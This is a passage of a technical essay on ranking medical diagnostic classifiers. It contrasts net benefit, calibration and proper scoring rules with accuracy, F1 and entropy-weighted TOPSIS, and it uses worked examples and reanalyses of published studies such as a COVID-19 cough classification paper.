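At ADNEX's recommended threshold of 10%, surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Across the clinicians' wider range of thresholds, that limit falls from 19 unnecessary operations per cancer at 5% to 1.5 at 40%. Van Calster and colleagues insist that medical arguments about the specific decision should determine the threshold. They reject choosing the threshold that maximizes recall plus specificity, because that treats the two as equally important.

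Published studies don't always manage this. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* evaluates net benefit at risk thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% because these are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% and below a risk at which doing nothing would be unreasonable. Only the upper limit has a clinical justification. The study mentions closer monitoring and drugs that stop bleeding as possible responses, and closer monitoring might well be worthwhile at a risk of 3%. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* has a better argument for its range of 5% to 30%, which is that at those risks a general practitioner can't tell from an examination alone whether to recommend a confirmatory blood test.

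The main objection to letting clinical costs decide is that nobody knows them. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast irradiation, uses net benefit but says that the profit and loss behind it are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. For example, no instrument can measure how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy.

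However, only the ratio of loss to gain matters, and the hospital team doesn't have to measure it precisely. To choose between B and C, the team only has to know whether p is above or below 7%. A gastroenterologist can say whether she would take biopsies from 14 patients to find one cancer.

The objection is stronger when experts disagree widely. If the team's clinicians gave the same 5% to 40% range as the ADNEX clinicians, each of the three candidates would be best somewhere in that range. The team could then use net benefit to see what its members disagree about, but not to settle the disagreement.

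Costs also differ between hospitals and between patients. One hospital may have a long waiting list for endoscopy, and one patient may dread surgery more than another. This is a good reason not to publish a single ranking for everyone. A study can instead publish the confusion-matrix counts or a decision curve, so that each hospital can find the result at its own p.

Which classifier is better also depends on prevalence. If recall and specificity stayed the same at a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, C would be better than B for any p below about 29%. With p set at 10%, that hospital should then choose C, while a hospital with 2% prevalence should choose B.

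### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A doctor who applies p to a model's predicted risks needs those risks to be well calibrated, so that about 10% of patients given a risk of 10% have the disease. Analysts usually check this with a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies over the whole range.

In the ADNEX data, 434 women had malignant tumours, but the predicted risks added up to only about 353. The model underestimated risk across almost the whole range, despite its ROC AUC of 0.91. Such errors near the threshold p can make a model worse than flagging everyone or nobody. *Decision curve analysis* describes two prostate cancer models, of which the one with the higher ROC AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated. A clinician can't choose between them from the AUCs and the miscalibration alone, but could by comparing their net benefits at a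 relevant p.

Under a proper scoring rule, no wrong set of probabilities can have a better expected score than the true ones. One example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). For patients whose true risk is 10%, predicting 10% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Predicting 0% gives 0.10 and predicting 30% gives 0.13, which are both worse because lower scores are better. The Brier score is strictly proper because only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. ROC AUC and net benefit are semi-proper because wrong probabilities can tie with the true ones but not beat them.

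Accuracy is improper at most thresholds, meaning that a wrong model can score higher than a correct one. Suppose clinicians follow up patients whose risk exceeds a threshold p of 10%, and 100 patients each have a true risk of 20%. A correct model flags all 100 and classifies about 20 correctly. A model that wrongly gives them a risk of 5% flags none and classifies about 80 correctly. The wrong model therefore has higher accuracy, although all 100 patients needed follow-up by the clinicians' own standard.

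Van Calster and colleagues saw the same thing happen with real data when they recalibrated ADNEX:

| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Accuracy at 10% | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| F1 at 10% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| MCC at 10% | 0.63 | 0.48 |

Correcting the underestimated risks pushed more women above 10%. The model found about 13 more cancers and raised about 105 more false alarms, or eight per cancer. This is just under the nine that the threshold allows, so net benefit rose slightly, while accuracy, F1 and MCC all fell sharply. A TOPSIS table built from those three metrics would have ranked the better-calibrated model last. (The team recalibrated and tested on the same women, so the Brier score probably flatters the new version a little.)

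### Hand's objection to ROC AUC

Someone who doesn't want to commit to one value of p could average over many. ROC AUC covers every threshold, but *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) argues that the way it averages is incoherent. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) restates and extends that argument.

They give a false positive a cost of c and a false negative a cost of 1 − c, so c plays the same role as p. For each c, a classifier has a threshold that minimizes total loss. One can then average this minimum loss over a range of c values, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. Hand showed that ROC AUC amounts to such an average, but with weights that depend on the classifier's own scores. It therefore applies different assumptions about how serious the errors are to two classifiers tested on the same patients.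 Hand and Anagnostopoulos call this "nonsensical", because the seriousness of a missed case depends on the disease and its treatment.

A simplified version of the argument uses the ROC curve through A, B and C. The part of the curve to the right of C covers 90% of the horizontal axis, but a team would choose to operate there only if p were below about 0.2%. For a weaker classifier with a recall of 0.60 at C's false positive rate, the same range would matter to a team with p up to about 0.9%. The areas under the two curves give this range the same weight, even though it reflects different clinical preferences for each classifier.

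Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of c for every classifier. Hand recommended reporting it twice, once with a distribution chosen for the problem and once with a standard one. The first standard distribution was symmetrical, which made little sense to researchers whose data had very few positives, so Hand and Anagnostopoulos proposed a new standard that peaks where c equals the prevalence.

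One problem with that default is that it bases the cost of a missed case on how rare the disease is, as balanced accuracy does. Another is that it is very broad. At 2% prevalence it peaks at 2%, but its average is 34%, and about 87% of its weight falls above 7%, where B beats C. A team that used it without checking would be assuming that false alarms matter far more than the peak suggests.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that ROC AUC has a coherent meaning as an average loss if one doesn't assume that users always set the best threshold for their costs. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) goes further and calls Hand's own assumptions about the cost distribution arbitrary.

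Hand and Anagnostopoulos object to ROC AUC only when the decision depends on comparing each patient's score with a threshold. Their objection doesn't affect its use as a measure of how well a model ranks patients. The dispute also matters less to a hospital team that can narrow p to a reasonable range, because the team doesn't need to average over values outside that range with either ROC AUC or the H measure.

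### What the 2025 guidance recommends

Van Calster and colleagues published the final version of their guidance in *The Lancet Digital Health* as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). It assesses 32 measures against two criteria: a measure should be proper, and it should either describe only statistical performance or correctly account for the costs of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, fourteen meet one, and only F1 meets neither.

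| Verdict | Measures |
|---|---|
| Essential | ROC AUC; calibration plot; a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve; plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the condition |
| Optional | Recall together with specificity; precision together with negative predictive value; Brier score; ROC and precision-recall curves |
| Inadvisable | Accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1, MCC, Cohen's kappa, PR AUC, partial ROC AUC |

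Most of the metrics in the medical TOPSIS studies are therefore ones that the guidance advises against or accepts only in pairs, as description. On this view, no choice of weights could fix the ranking, because the metrics can give the wrong model a higher score.

The guidance also rejects the argument that rare diseases need special metrics. A disease's rarity does not indicate how bad it is to miss. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling ROC AUC misleading when positives are rare, but they add that no ROC AUC, however high, shows that a model is useful.

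They also object to minimum recall levels, because the threshold needed to detect at least 90% of cancers, for example, depends on the prevalence and on how well the classifier performs. In the example, only C meets that minimum, so the rule would select C even for doctors who would rather have no classifier. This criticism applies to the RARE25 competition's comparison at 90% recall, although fixing recall is still a fair way to compare models whose thresholds differ.

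The essential measures are mainly for judging whether a single model is fit for use. Van Calster and colleagues consider strictly proper measures such as the Brier score more relevant when a team is choosing among several models, provided it tests every model on the same patients. This comparison needs predicted risks, so it can't include classifiers that give only a yes or no.

### Leaving conflicts unranked

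Critics who would leave close models unranked ask what the metrics can establish before anyone has agreed on costs. One classifier Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Anyone who cares about those criteria should prefer the first classifier, whatever weights they use.

None of A, B and C dominates another, because recall ranks them in the opposite order to the other three metrics. If the three are one model at three thresholds, this was inevitable, because lowering the threshold can never raise both recall and specificity.

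Dominance ranks only one of the 15 pairs of classifiers in the corrected heart-disease table, placing XGBoost above k-nearest neighbours. That leaves five of the six classifiers as candidates.

Hand and colleagues list this incomplete order among the risks of using a profile of several metrics. They tested four classifiers on two datasets with ten metrics and found that a classifier's rank could change radically from one metric to the next. Counting wins doesn't solve the problem, because A can beat B on most metrics while B beats C and C beats A. In the 10,000-patient example, counting wins gives a consistent order but puts A first, because classifiers that rarely flag anyone score better on three of the four metrics.

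Pareto dominance also fails to remove some useless classifiers. The flag-nobody classifier has perfect specificity, so none of the three candidates dominates it. A classifier that flags everyone has perfect recall, so it isn't removed either. Adding more metrics makes dominance rarer, because the weaker model might score higher on any of them.

### Stochastic dominance over many datasets

Researchers who compare algorithms usually test them on many datasets, and the ranking may differ between datasets. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022) propose a way to combine the datasets without fixing weights for the metrics. They think analysts should avoid aggregation unless the problem has a natural way to do it.

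Their method treats the datasets as a random sample and assumes a utility function that turns a set of metric values into a single number for how good the result is. Under ordinary stochastic dominance, one classifier dominates another only if its average utility over the datasets is at least as high for every utility function that rises when a metric improves.

This standard is hard to meet because some of the utility functions are very odd. One might assign more utility to a rise in accuracy from 0.80 to 0.81 than to a rise from 0.81 to 0.95. The generalized version excludes such functions by requiring that an improvement at least as large as another on every metric add at least as much utility. With fewer functions to satisfy, more pairs of classifiers become comparable.

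A computer can check each pair of classifiers by solving a linear programme that finds the permitted utility function least favourable to the supposed winner. If the supposed winner still scores at least as well as the other classifier, it dominates. A setting called δ excludes utility functions that barely respond to real improvements, so the method can leave fewer pairs unranked.

Jansen and colleagues compared eight algorithms on 16 public datasets, using accuracy, ROC AUC and the Brier score. Ordinary stochastic dominance ordered only two of the 28 pairs, placing gradient boosting and boosted stumps (very small decision trees) above a single decision tree. Even with δ at zero, the generalized version placed gradient boosting above all seven others. With δ at its maximum, random forest and boosted stumps were still unordered, as were two similar forms of regression.

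It is less certain whether this order would hold for other datasets. With δ at zero, no pair remained significant after correction for multiple tests. With a tiny positive δ, Jansen and colleagues count eleven comparisons as significant, seven against the single decision tree. Under a Bonferroni correction for all 56 directed comparisons, only four of the eleven remain significant, all against that tree.

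For a hospital with a single test set, the method adds little. When δ is zero, any weighted sum of the metrics with positive weights is a permitted utility function. If each of two classifiers is better on some metric, some weights favour one and some favour the other, so neither dominates. A, B and C would remain unordered, as they do under Pareto dominance. The method is better suited to choosing which algorithms to trial than which one to install.

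### Near-equal models from automated software

Models can also be hard to rank because they score almost the same. AutoML software trains many models automatically and usually returns the one with the best score on a single metric. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, ran two such packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, and compared the best model from each package on six metrics:

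| Metric | AutoGluon average | H2O average | Datasets won by AutoGluon | Datasets won by H2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.883 | 0.875 | 24 | 4 |
| Precision | 0.793 | 0.658 | 22 | 5 |
| ROC AUC | 0.856 | 0.852 | 18 | 10 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.719 | 0.764 | 7 | 21 |
| F1 | 0.594 | 0.638 | 5 | 22 |
| Recall | 0.559 | 0.741 | 2 | 25 |

Each package clearly beats the other on some metrics. One has higher precision and the other has higher recall, which resembles the pattern from A to C. ROC AUC differs by less than 0.004 on average, so the packages probably differ more in where they set their thresholds than in how well they rank cases. On a dataset of hospital patients with diabetes, AutoGluon had an accuracy of 91.3% against 88.6%, but its ROC AUC was only 0.003 higher.

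Woźnica and colleagues focused on the models that each package trained but didn't return. They collected all those that scored within a set tolerance of the best model, from 1% to 25%, a group known as a Rashomon set. They measured the share of cases in which at least one of these models gave a different prediction from the best one, and the largest share of predictions that could change if a user switched models. H2O's models differed more on both measures. They also differed more in which features of the data mattered, so a user could pick a model for the explanation it seemed to support without giving up much performance.

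The comparison between the packages isn't entirely fair, because Woźnica and colleagues had to cap H2O at 20 models and calculated feature importance differently for some of them. Most of the datasets also come from business. But whichever package is more affected, classifiers with identical scores can disagree about individual patients. Two classifiers could each find 120 of the 200 ill patients and raise 180 false alarms, as B does, and still flag different people. Every metric would be identical, and so would their TOPSIS scores, but the choice between them would determine which patients went for a biopsy.

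The software from this study can display the models that no other model dominates on two chosen metrics. It can also use a weighted sum to pick one model from those that are nearly best on both. The user can set the weights or have the software calculate them, for example by entropy. So even researchers who want to keep near-equal models in view expect that someone will eventually need just one.

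### When a partial order leaves no choice

The hospital will install one classifier, and it can't choose one from a finding that A, B and C are incomparable. If the team refuses to rank them, the hospital will probably end up with whichever model is cheapest or has the most senior supporter, and nobody will have examined how much that choice gives up on one criterion to gain on another.

Defenders of partial orders can reply that leaving close models unranked is better than ranking them by arbitrary weights. This seems right for a published comparison, because researchers can't know every reader's costs but can still rule out dominated models. A hospital can estimate its own costs, at least roughly, so it has less excuse for leaving close models unranked.

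A rough range for p may be enough to choose a model. Suppose the team's clinicians can't agree on p but all place it between 10% and 30%. B has a higher net benefit than both A and C at every value in that range. C is better than A below about 14% and worse above it, but the team doesn't need to rank those two to install B. If the agreed range were 5% to 10% instead, B and C would both remain possible, and the clinicians would only have to decide whether they would accept 13 false alarms to find one more case.

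If two classifiers are still tied after that, the team can reasonably decide on other grounds, such as price, ease of use or performance in particular groups of patients. It could also look at the patients the two classify differently, since the choice affects only those patients' care.

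## Do entropy weights reflect what matters?

When the hospital team calculated entropy weights from the table, recall received 71% of the total weight and specificity 0.3%, and C ranked first. None of the clinicians had said how much a missed case matters. Defenders of entropy weights consider it an advantage that the method needs no such judgment. Critics reply that the 71% reflects only how much recall varies among A, B and C.

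Basilio, Pereira and colleagues (2025) argue in *Iterative Random Weight EC-TOPSIS Method for Ranking Companies on Social Media* that entropy weighting should make the result more impartial because it takes people out of the weighting, and experts may have private, corporate or political reasons to favour one option. Many analysts seem to agree, since *Sensitivity Assessment of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods in Chemical Engineering Optimization Applications* (2024) reports that entropy is frequently cited as the most popular weighting technique.

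In this field, an "objective" weighting method is one that calculates weights from the decision matrix alone, without using anyone's preferences (*Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering*, 2024). This definition covers only where the weights come from, so an objective method can still produce poor weights. For example, weighting each metric by the last digit of its column total would count as objective, even though that digit is unrelated to the metric's importance.

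Roszkowska (2026), in *Entropy and Normalization in MCDA*, distinguishes between how much the options differ on a criterion and how important that criterion is. Entropy weighting conflates the two, but a criterion can be essential even when the options barely differ on it. Zhu, Tian and Yan (2020), in *Effectiveness of Entropy Weight Method in Decision-Making*, conclude that entropy weights cannot correctly reflect importance.

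### Why metrics close to 1 get almost no weight

A criterion's weight is proportional to 1 − entropy. When the values in a column are fairly close together, this is approximately

1 − entropy ≈ (standard deviation / mean)² / (2 ln m)

where m is the number of classifiers. The weight therefore depends on the spread relative to the mean, and on the square of it.

| | Mean of A, B, C | Standard deviation | Relative spread | 1 − entropy |
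|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.951 | 0.036 | 4% | 0.0007 |
| Precision | 0.352 | 0.145 | 41% | 0.087 |
| Recall | 0.533 | 0.330 | 62% | 0.213 |
| Specificity | 0.960 | 0.043 | 4% | 0.0009 |

A metric whose values are all near 1 can't have much relative spread. For a rare disease, this particularly affects specificity, because any usable classifier needs high specificity. C's specificity of 0.900 is only 0.082 below B's 0.982, but C raises 800 more false alarms in 10,000 patients.

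A column with little spread does little to separate the candidates, but TOPSIS already accounts for this without entropy weights, so adding them counts the spread twice. After vector normalization, the gap between best and worst is 0.74 for recall and 0.06 for specificity, so with equal weights recall has about 12 times the influence. Entropy weights multiply the larger gap by 0.707 and the smaller by 0.003, which raises the ratio to about 3,000.

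Conversely, if the team had three candidates with recalls of 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62, entropy weighting would give recall hardly any weight, even though missing a patient would do just as much harm.

### One more model, or one changed number

The weights depend on which candidates are being compared. Suppose someone adds a useless classifier that flags everyone. It has a recall of 1, a specificity of 0, and an accuracy and precision of 0.02.

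| | Weight with A, B and C | Weight with the useless classifier added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| Precision | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Recall | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Specificity | 0.003 | 0.28 |

Specificity now has more weight than recall. The disease, the patients and the three serious candidates are the same as before.

A much smaller change can also affect entropy weights. In *Specific Character of Objective Methods for Determining Weights of Criteria*, Mukhametzyanov (2021) took a table of eight options and five criteria and changed one of its 40 numbers from 85 to 72. The entropy weight of that criterion rose from 0.146 to 0.231, and the ranking of the options changed. Weights based on the standard deviation hardly moved (from 0.2102 to 0.2104). The calculation had first rescaled the column so that its lowest value, 71, became 0. This put the new value close to 0, where entropy is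 very sensitive because the logarithm is steep.

Columns with many zeros are an even worse problem. In a simulated choice between sites for a water supply, Zhu and colleagues found that these zeros could give a criterion a very large weight even when it did little to distinguish the sites. The same could easily happen with classifiers. If nine out of ten have a false positive rate of 0 and the tenth has a rate of 1%, the tenth accounts for the whole column total. Entropy is then 0, and the criterion gets the largest weight the formula allows, even though the classifiers differ by at most one percentage point.

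### Specificity or false positive rate?

The clearest evidence against reading the weights as importance comes from writing the same information in another way. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, so a table can list either. For A, B and C it is 0.002, 0.018 and 0.100, and lower is better. Replacing specificity with it and repeating the whole calculation gives this:

| | Table lists specificity | Table lists false positive rate |
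|---|---|---|
| Weight of accuracy | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Weight of precision | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Weight of recall | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Weight of specificity or false positive rate | 0.003 | 0.64 |
| Closeness of A, B, C | 0.22, 0.63, 0.78 | 0.77, 0.81, 0.23 |
| Order | C, B, A | B, A, C |

C goes from first to last. Subtracting a column from 1 leaves its standard deviation at 0.043 but lowers its mean from 0.960 to 0.040. The standard deviation relative to the mean therefore rises from 4% to 107%. The formula squares this ratio, so 1 − entropy rises from 0.0009 to 0.536.

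No clinical reason justifies giving false alarms 0.3% of the weight under one name and 64% under another. The other metrics' weights also depend on how they are expressed. If the team lists all four metrics as error rates, accuracy's weight rises from 0.2% to 23% and precision's falls from 29% to 2%. B again ranks first, with A second.

This also weakens the argument about impartiality, because a developer can favor C by submitting specificity, or B by submitting the false positive rate, without adjusting any weights directly.

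### Does min-max scaling solve the problem?

Many analysts rescale each column before calculating entropy, so that the worst value becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. The formula is (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) for a criterion where higher is better, and (maximum − value) / (maximum − minimum) for one where lower is better. Specificity and the false positive rate then produce the same column, with 1 for A, 0.83 for B and 0 for C.

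This does equalize their weights. Accuracy, precision, recall and either version of the fourth criterion each get between 0.24 and 0.26. But if TOPSIS still uses vector normalization to measure the distances, the order remains sensitive to the choice:

| Scaling for the weights | Scaling for the distances | Order with specificity | Order with false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Vector | C, B, A | B, A, C |
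| Min-max | Vector | B, C, A | B, A, C |
| Min-max | Min-max | B, A, C | B, A, C |

Only min-max scaling at both steps removes the effect completely, so a team that insists on entropy weights should use it.

It also has drawbacks. C now comes last because the small gaps in accuracy and specificity count as much as the large gap in recall, as they did under VIKOR with equal weights. And with three candidates, each criterion's weight depends only on where the middle value falls between the best and the worst. B is nearer the best on every metric, so the weights are almost equal and entropy contributes very little.

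Min-max scaling can greatly change the weights. In Mukhametzyanov's table, it cut one criterion's weight from 0.612 to 0.223 and raised another's from 0.028 to 0.146. Mukhametzyanov concludes that anyone who can manipulate the scaling can also manipulate the weights. Roszkowska describes entropy weighting as common both with and without prior scaling.

### The COVID-19 cough study

*An Ensemble-Based Multi-Criteria Decision Making Method for COVID-19 Cough Classification* (Chowdhury, Kabir and Rahman, 2021) shows several of these problems together. It compares ten classifiers, including logistic regression, a random forest and k-nearest neighbours, for detecting COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. The classifiers use 193 numbers describing the frequencies in each recording.

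| Dataset | Coughs with COVID-19 | Coughs without |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, asymptomatic group | 141 | 298 |
| Cambridge, symptomatic group | 54 | 32 |
| Coswara | 185 | 1,134 |
| Virufy | 48 | 73 |
| Virufy combined with NoCoCoDa | 121 | 73 |

The researchers ranked the classifiers only on the two Cambridge groups and used the other data to test the models they recommended. They trained the classifiers in three ways: on the data as they were, with SMOTE, and with SMOTE plus a search for each classifier's best settings. They adjusted the threshold in all three. For each strategy, they calculated eight metrics, derived entropy weights and applied TOPSIS.

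The eight criteria included specificity and the false positive rate, and also recall and the false negative rate, which is one minus recall. These were the weights for the asymptomatic group:

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| ROC AUC | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| F1 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Specificity | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
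| False positive rate | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Recall | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| False negative rate | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Chowdhury and colleagues write that the criterion with the highest weight is the most important one. If so, the false negative rate mattered more than three times as much as recall under strategy 1. In the symptomatic group under strategy 3, the false negative rate had a weight of 0.37 and recall had a weight of 0.07. The false positive rate would also have been the most important criterion before the team applied SMOTE and one of the least important afterwards.

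The published metrics are enough to reproduce one of these pairs. Under strategy 1, specificity ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, and the ten classifiers were 7, 3, 6, 3, 4, 7, 1, 0, 4 and 7 hundredths above the minimum, a total of 42. The false positive rate ranged from 0.02 to 0.09, and the classifiers were 0, 4, 1, 4, 3, 0, 6, 7, 3 and 0 hundredths above its minimum, a total of 28. Dividing each number by its total and applying the entropy formula gives 1 − entropy of 0.093 for specificity and 0.205 for the false positive rate. The sum of 1 − entropy over all eight criteria is 0.83, and dividing by that sum gives the published weights of 0.11 and 0.25.

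So the team used min-max scaling, but without reversing the criteria for which lower values are better. Reversing them would have given the two criteria in each pair equal weights, but each kind of error would still have had two columns.

The extra weight on the false positive rate affected which classifiers scored well. Under strategy 1, the random forest had a false negative rate of 0.38 and a false positive rate of 0.03. HGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes, had rates of 0.44 and 0.02. Among the 439 coughs, HGBoost missed about eight more infections and raised about three fewer false alarms. HGBoost still got the higher TOPSIS score, 0.920 against 0.871, because one percentage point on the false positive rate counted about ten times as much as one on the false negative rate. That is a strange weighting for a test meant to screen for an infectious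 disease.

The team combined the strategies by averaging each classifier's three closeness scores. It also held a vote, in which the best classifier under each strategy got ten points and the worst got one.

| | Asymptomatic: average | Asymptomatic: points | Symptomatic: average | Symptomatic: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-Trees | 0.835 | 26 | 0.836 | 28 |
| HGBoost | 0.821 | 27 | 0.435 | 7 |
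| Random forest | 0.807 | 25 | 0.743 | 25 |

Averaging and voting produced different winners for the asymptomatic group, Extra-Trees and HGBoost, and Chowdhury and colleagues recommended both over the other models. But in the symptomatic group, HGBoost came last of the ten by both methods. (The points seem to contain an error, because HGBoost had the eighth-best score under strategy 2 but received only one point. Correcting this would lift it to ninth in the vote but leave it last on the average.) The random forest came second or third by both methods in both groups, so it better fits the study's stated aim of finding models that perform consistently.

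The duplicated columns caused the disagreement by counting the same errors twice, which favored HGBoost. Without the false positive and false negative rates, the average scores for the asymptomatic group are 0.89 for Extra-Trees, 0.83 for the random forest and 0.80 for HGBoost, and the points are 28, 26 and 24 respectively. Extra-Trees now ranks first on both measures, and HGBoost drops to third.

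The tests on other data don't support the recommendation either. On Coswara, the largest dataset, Extra-Trees had a ROC AUC of 0.64 and HGBoost 0.66. Both did far better on the combined dataset (0.97 and 0.98). But more than half of the positive coughs in that dataset came from media interviews and none of the negative ones did, so a classifier could have scored well by recognizing the type of recording.

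Double entries of this kind also occur outside cough studies. *Protein Fitness Prediction Is Impacted by the Interplay of Language Models* ranks ways of preparing data for a classifier, and its criteria include both precision and the false discovery rate, which is one minus precision.

### When training time outweighs sensitivity

Other data-driven methods can have the same weakness. *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024) presents MEREC as an alternative to measuring variability directly. MEREC removes one criterion at a time, which is supposed to capture how much each contributes to the decision. However, a study of heart disease suggests that it also gives more weight to criteria whose values are more spread out.

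Ashika and Grace (2025), in *Enhancing heart disease prediction with stacked ensemble and MCDM-based ranking*, compared five stacks on eight criteria. A stack is a group of classifiers whose predictions feed into one final classifier. Training time received a weight of 0.37, while sensitivity received 0.06.

| | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | Training time (seconds) | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
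| Stack 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Stack 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.33 | 0.71 |
| Stack 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.83 | 0.61 |
| Stack 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Stack 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.16 | 0.42 |

The closeness scores in the last column are calculated from the published metrics and weights, and Stack 4's matches the 0.89 that Ashika and Grace report. Stacks 2 to 5 had identical results on every measure of prediction, so Stack 4 ranked first only because it trained 0.74 seconds faster than the next fastest of the four. Ashika and Grace instead attribute its rank to "superior predictive performance and robustness".

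Training time is harmless as a tie-breaker, but here it outweighed accuracy. Stack 1 scored higher than Stack 5 because of a one-time difference of three seconds in training, even though it misdiagnosed a quarter of the patients and Stack 5 misdiagnosed one in fifty.

MEREC works with the logarithms of ratios. The longest training time was almost 19 times the shortest, while the best accuracy was 1.3 times the worst, so training time had far more effect on the overall scores. MEREC also failed the recoding test, because it gave mean absolute error a weight of 0.23 and accuracy a weight of 0.07, even though the error is one minus accuracy for yes-or-no predictions.

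The metrics published for the individual classifiers are consistent with a test set of 308 patients, but the study describes only 303 records in total. If some records were duplicated, copies could have ended up in both the training and the test data. This might explain how tree-based models reached 98% accuracy from age, blood pressure and cholesterol alone, while logistic regression reached only 62%.

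### Removing duplicates

Defenders of data-driven weights can reply that these are mistakes in applying the method, and that a careful analyst would drop redundant metrics first. The recalculation shows that this would have helped in the cough study, and it takes almost no effort.

However, it doesn't specify which of two equivalent metrics to keep. The table for A, B and C never had duplicates of specificity, yet its ranking still depended on whether the team listed specificity or the false positive rate. Many metrics also overlap without being exact copies. At 2% prevalence, accuracy and specificity correlate at 0.996 across the three candidates, but few teams would consider accuracy a duplicate.

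Mukhametzyanov suggests handling overlap automatically. The adjusted weight is proportional to

(1 − entropy) × the sum of (1 − correlation) over the criteria

so a criterion that moves closely with the others loses weight. The team has to make all the columns point in the same direction first. Specificity and the unflipped false positive rate have a correlation of −1, and since 1 − (−1) is 2, the formula would reward the duplication it should penalize. Mukhametzyanov's remedy for the same flaw in CRITIC is to ignore the sign of the correlation. Mukhametzyanov also concedes that there is no standard for judging whether one set of weights is better than another, so the benefit of the adjustment is hard to prove.

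### Blending with expert weights

The more ambitious reply is to combine entropy weights with human judgement. Chen (2020), in *A Novel Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Model for Building Material Supplier Selection*, argues that expert weights and data-driven weights each often give biased results when used alone. Chen combines entropy with the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), in which experts compare the criteria two at a time. Roszkowska also thinks entropy works better as part of a hybrid than alone.

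Some hybrids use no expert judgement. The method of Basilio and colleagues uses entropy and CRITIC to set a range for each weight, draws many random sets of weights from those ranges, and gives each option the rank it receives most often. Users can optionally add a third source, such as experts. For A, B and C, recall's range would be 0.48 to 0.71 and precision's 0.17 to 0.29. C ranks first throughout these ranges, so it would come first in all of thousands of draws without anyone having considered the harm of a false alarm.

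*Entropy Method for Decision Making with Uncertainty* (Przybyła-Kasperek, 2026) describes another hybrid, which combines entropy with a measure of spread that is less sensitive to outliers. This should make the weights steadier when one candidate is unusually bad, but they would still measure spread.

There is limited evidence on how closely data-driven weights match an expert's. *A Strong Sustainability Paradigm Based Analytical Hierarchy Process (SSP-AHP) Method* (2023) ranked countries' healthcare systems and found that CRITIC reflected an expert's preferences more accurately than entropy did. The comparison involved one expert and one problem, and it ranked countries, so it provides little evidence about classifiers.

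Suppose the team's clinicians give recall and specificity 40% each and precision 20%. A common way to blend these with entropy weights is to multiply each expert weight by the entropy weight and rescale the results to add up to 100%. Specificity then drops from 40% to 0.3%, and recall rises to 83%. If the table lists the same information as the false positive rate instead, that criterion gets 68% and recall 27%. The clinicians weighted the two criteria equally, but the blended weights favor recall under one label and the false positive rate under the other.

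Averaging the two sets of weights has a milder effect, leaving specificity with about 20% of the weight. But with either blend, C ranks first if the table lists specificity, and B does if it lists the false positive rate. The same is true with the clinicians' weights alone. Vector normalization still treats the two columns differently, so expert weights need consistent scaling too.

Mukhametzyanov warns that multiplying weights can amplify errors, and sees blending mainly as a formal way to make discrepancies between methods disappear. The paper recommends equal weights in most applications and expert judgement otherwise.

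Another problem with asking experts for percentages is that, when comparing classifiers, a 40% weight on recall has no fixed meaning. Its effect depends on the scaling and on which other models are in the table. If clinicians instead say how many false alarms they would accept per case found, the team can rank the models by net benefit, and mixing in entropy weights could only move the ranking away from the clinicians' answer.

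## Are the rankings stable?

C ranked first with entropy weights, second with equal weights and last when the table listed the false positive rate instead of specificity. The order can also change if the team rescales the columns, uses another ranking method, adds a candidate or tests the classifiers on different patients. If small changes like these alter which classifier ranks first, the ranking is a weak reason to install that classifier.

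Analysts usually measure how far two rankings agree with Spearman's rank correlation:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / [n × (n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of classifiers and d is the difference between a classifier's two ranks. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Equal weights gave the order B, C, A and entropy weights gave C, B, A. B and C each moved one place, so Σ d² is 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Replacing specificity with the false positive rate changed the order from C, B, A to B, A, C, which gives a rank correlation of −0.5.

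In a longer list, the rank correlation barely falls when the top two classifiers swap places. With ten classifiers, it is still 0.988. A hospital that will install one model should therefore check separately whether first place changed.

### Rescaling the columns

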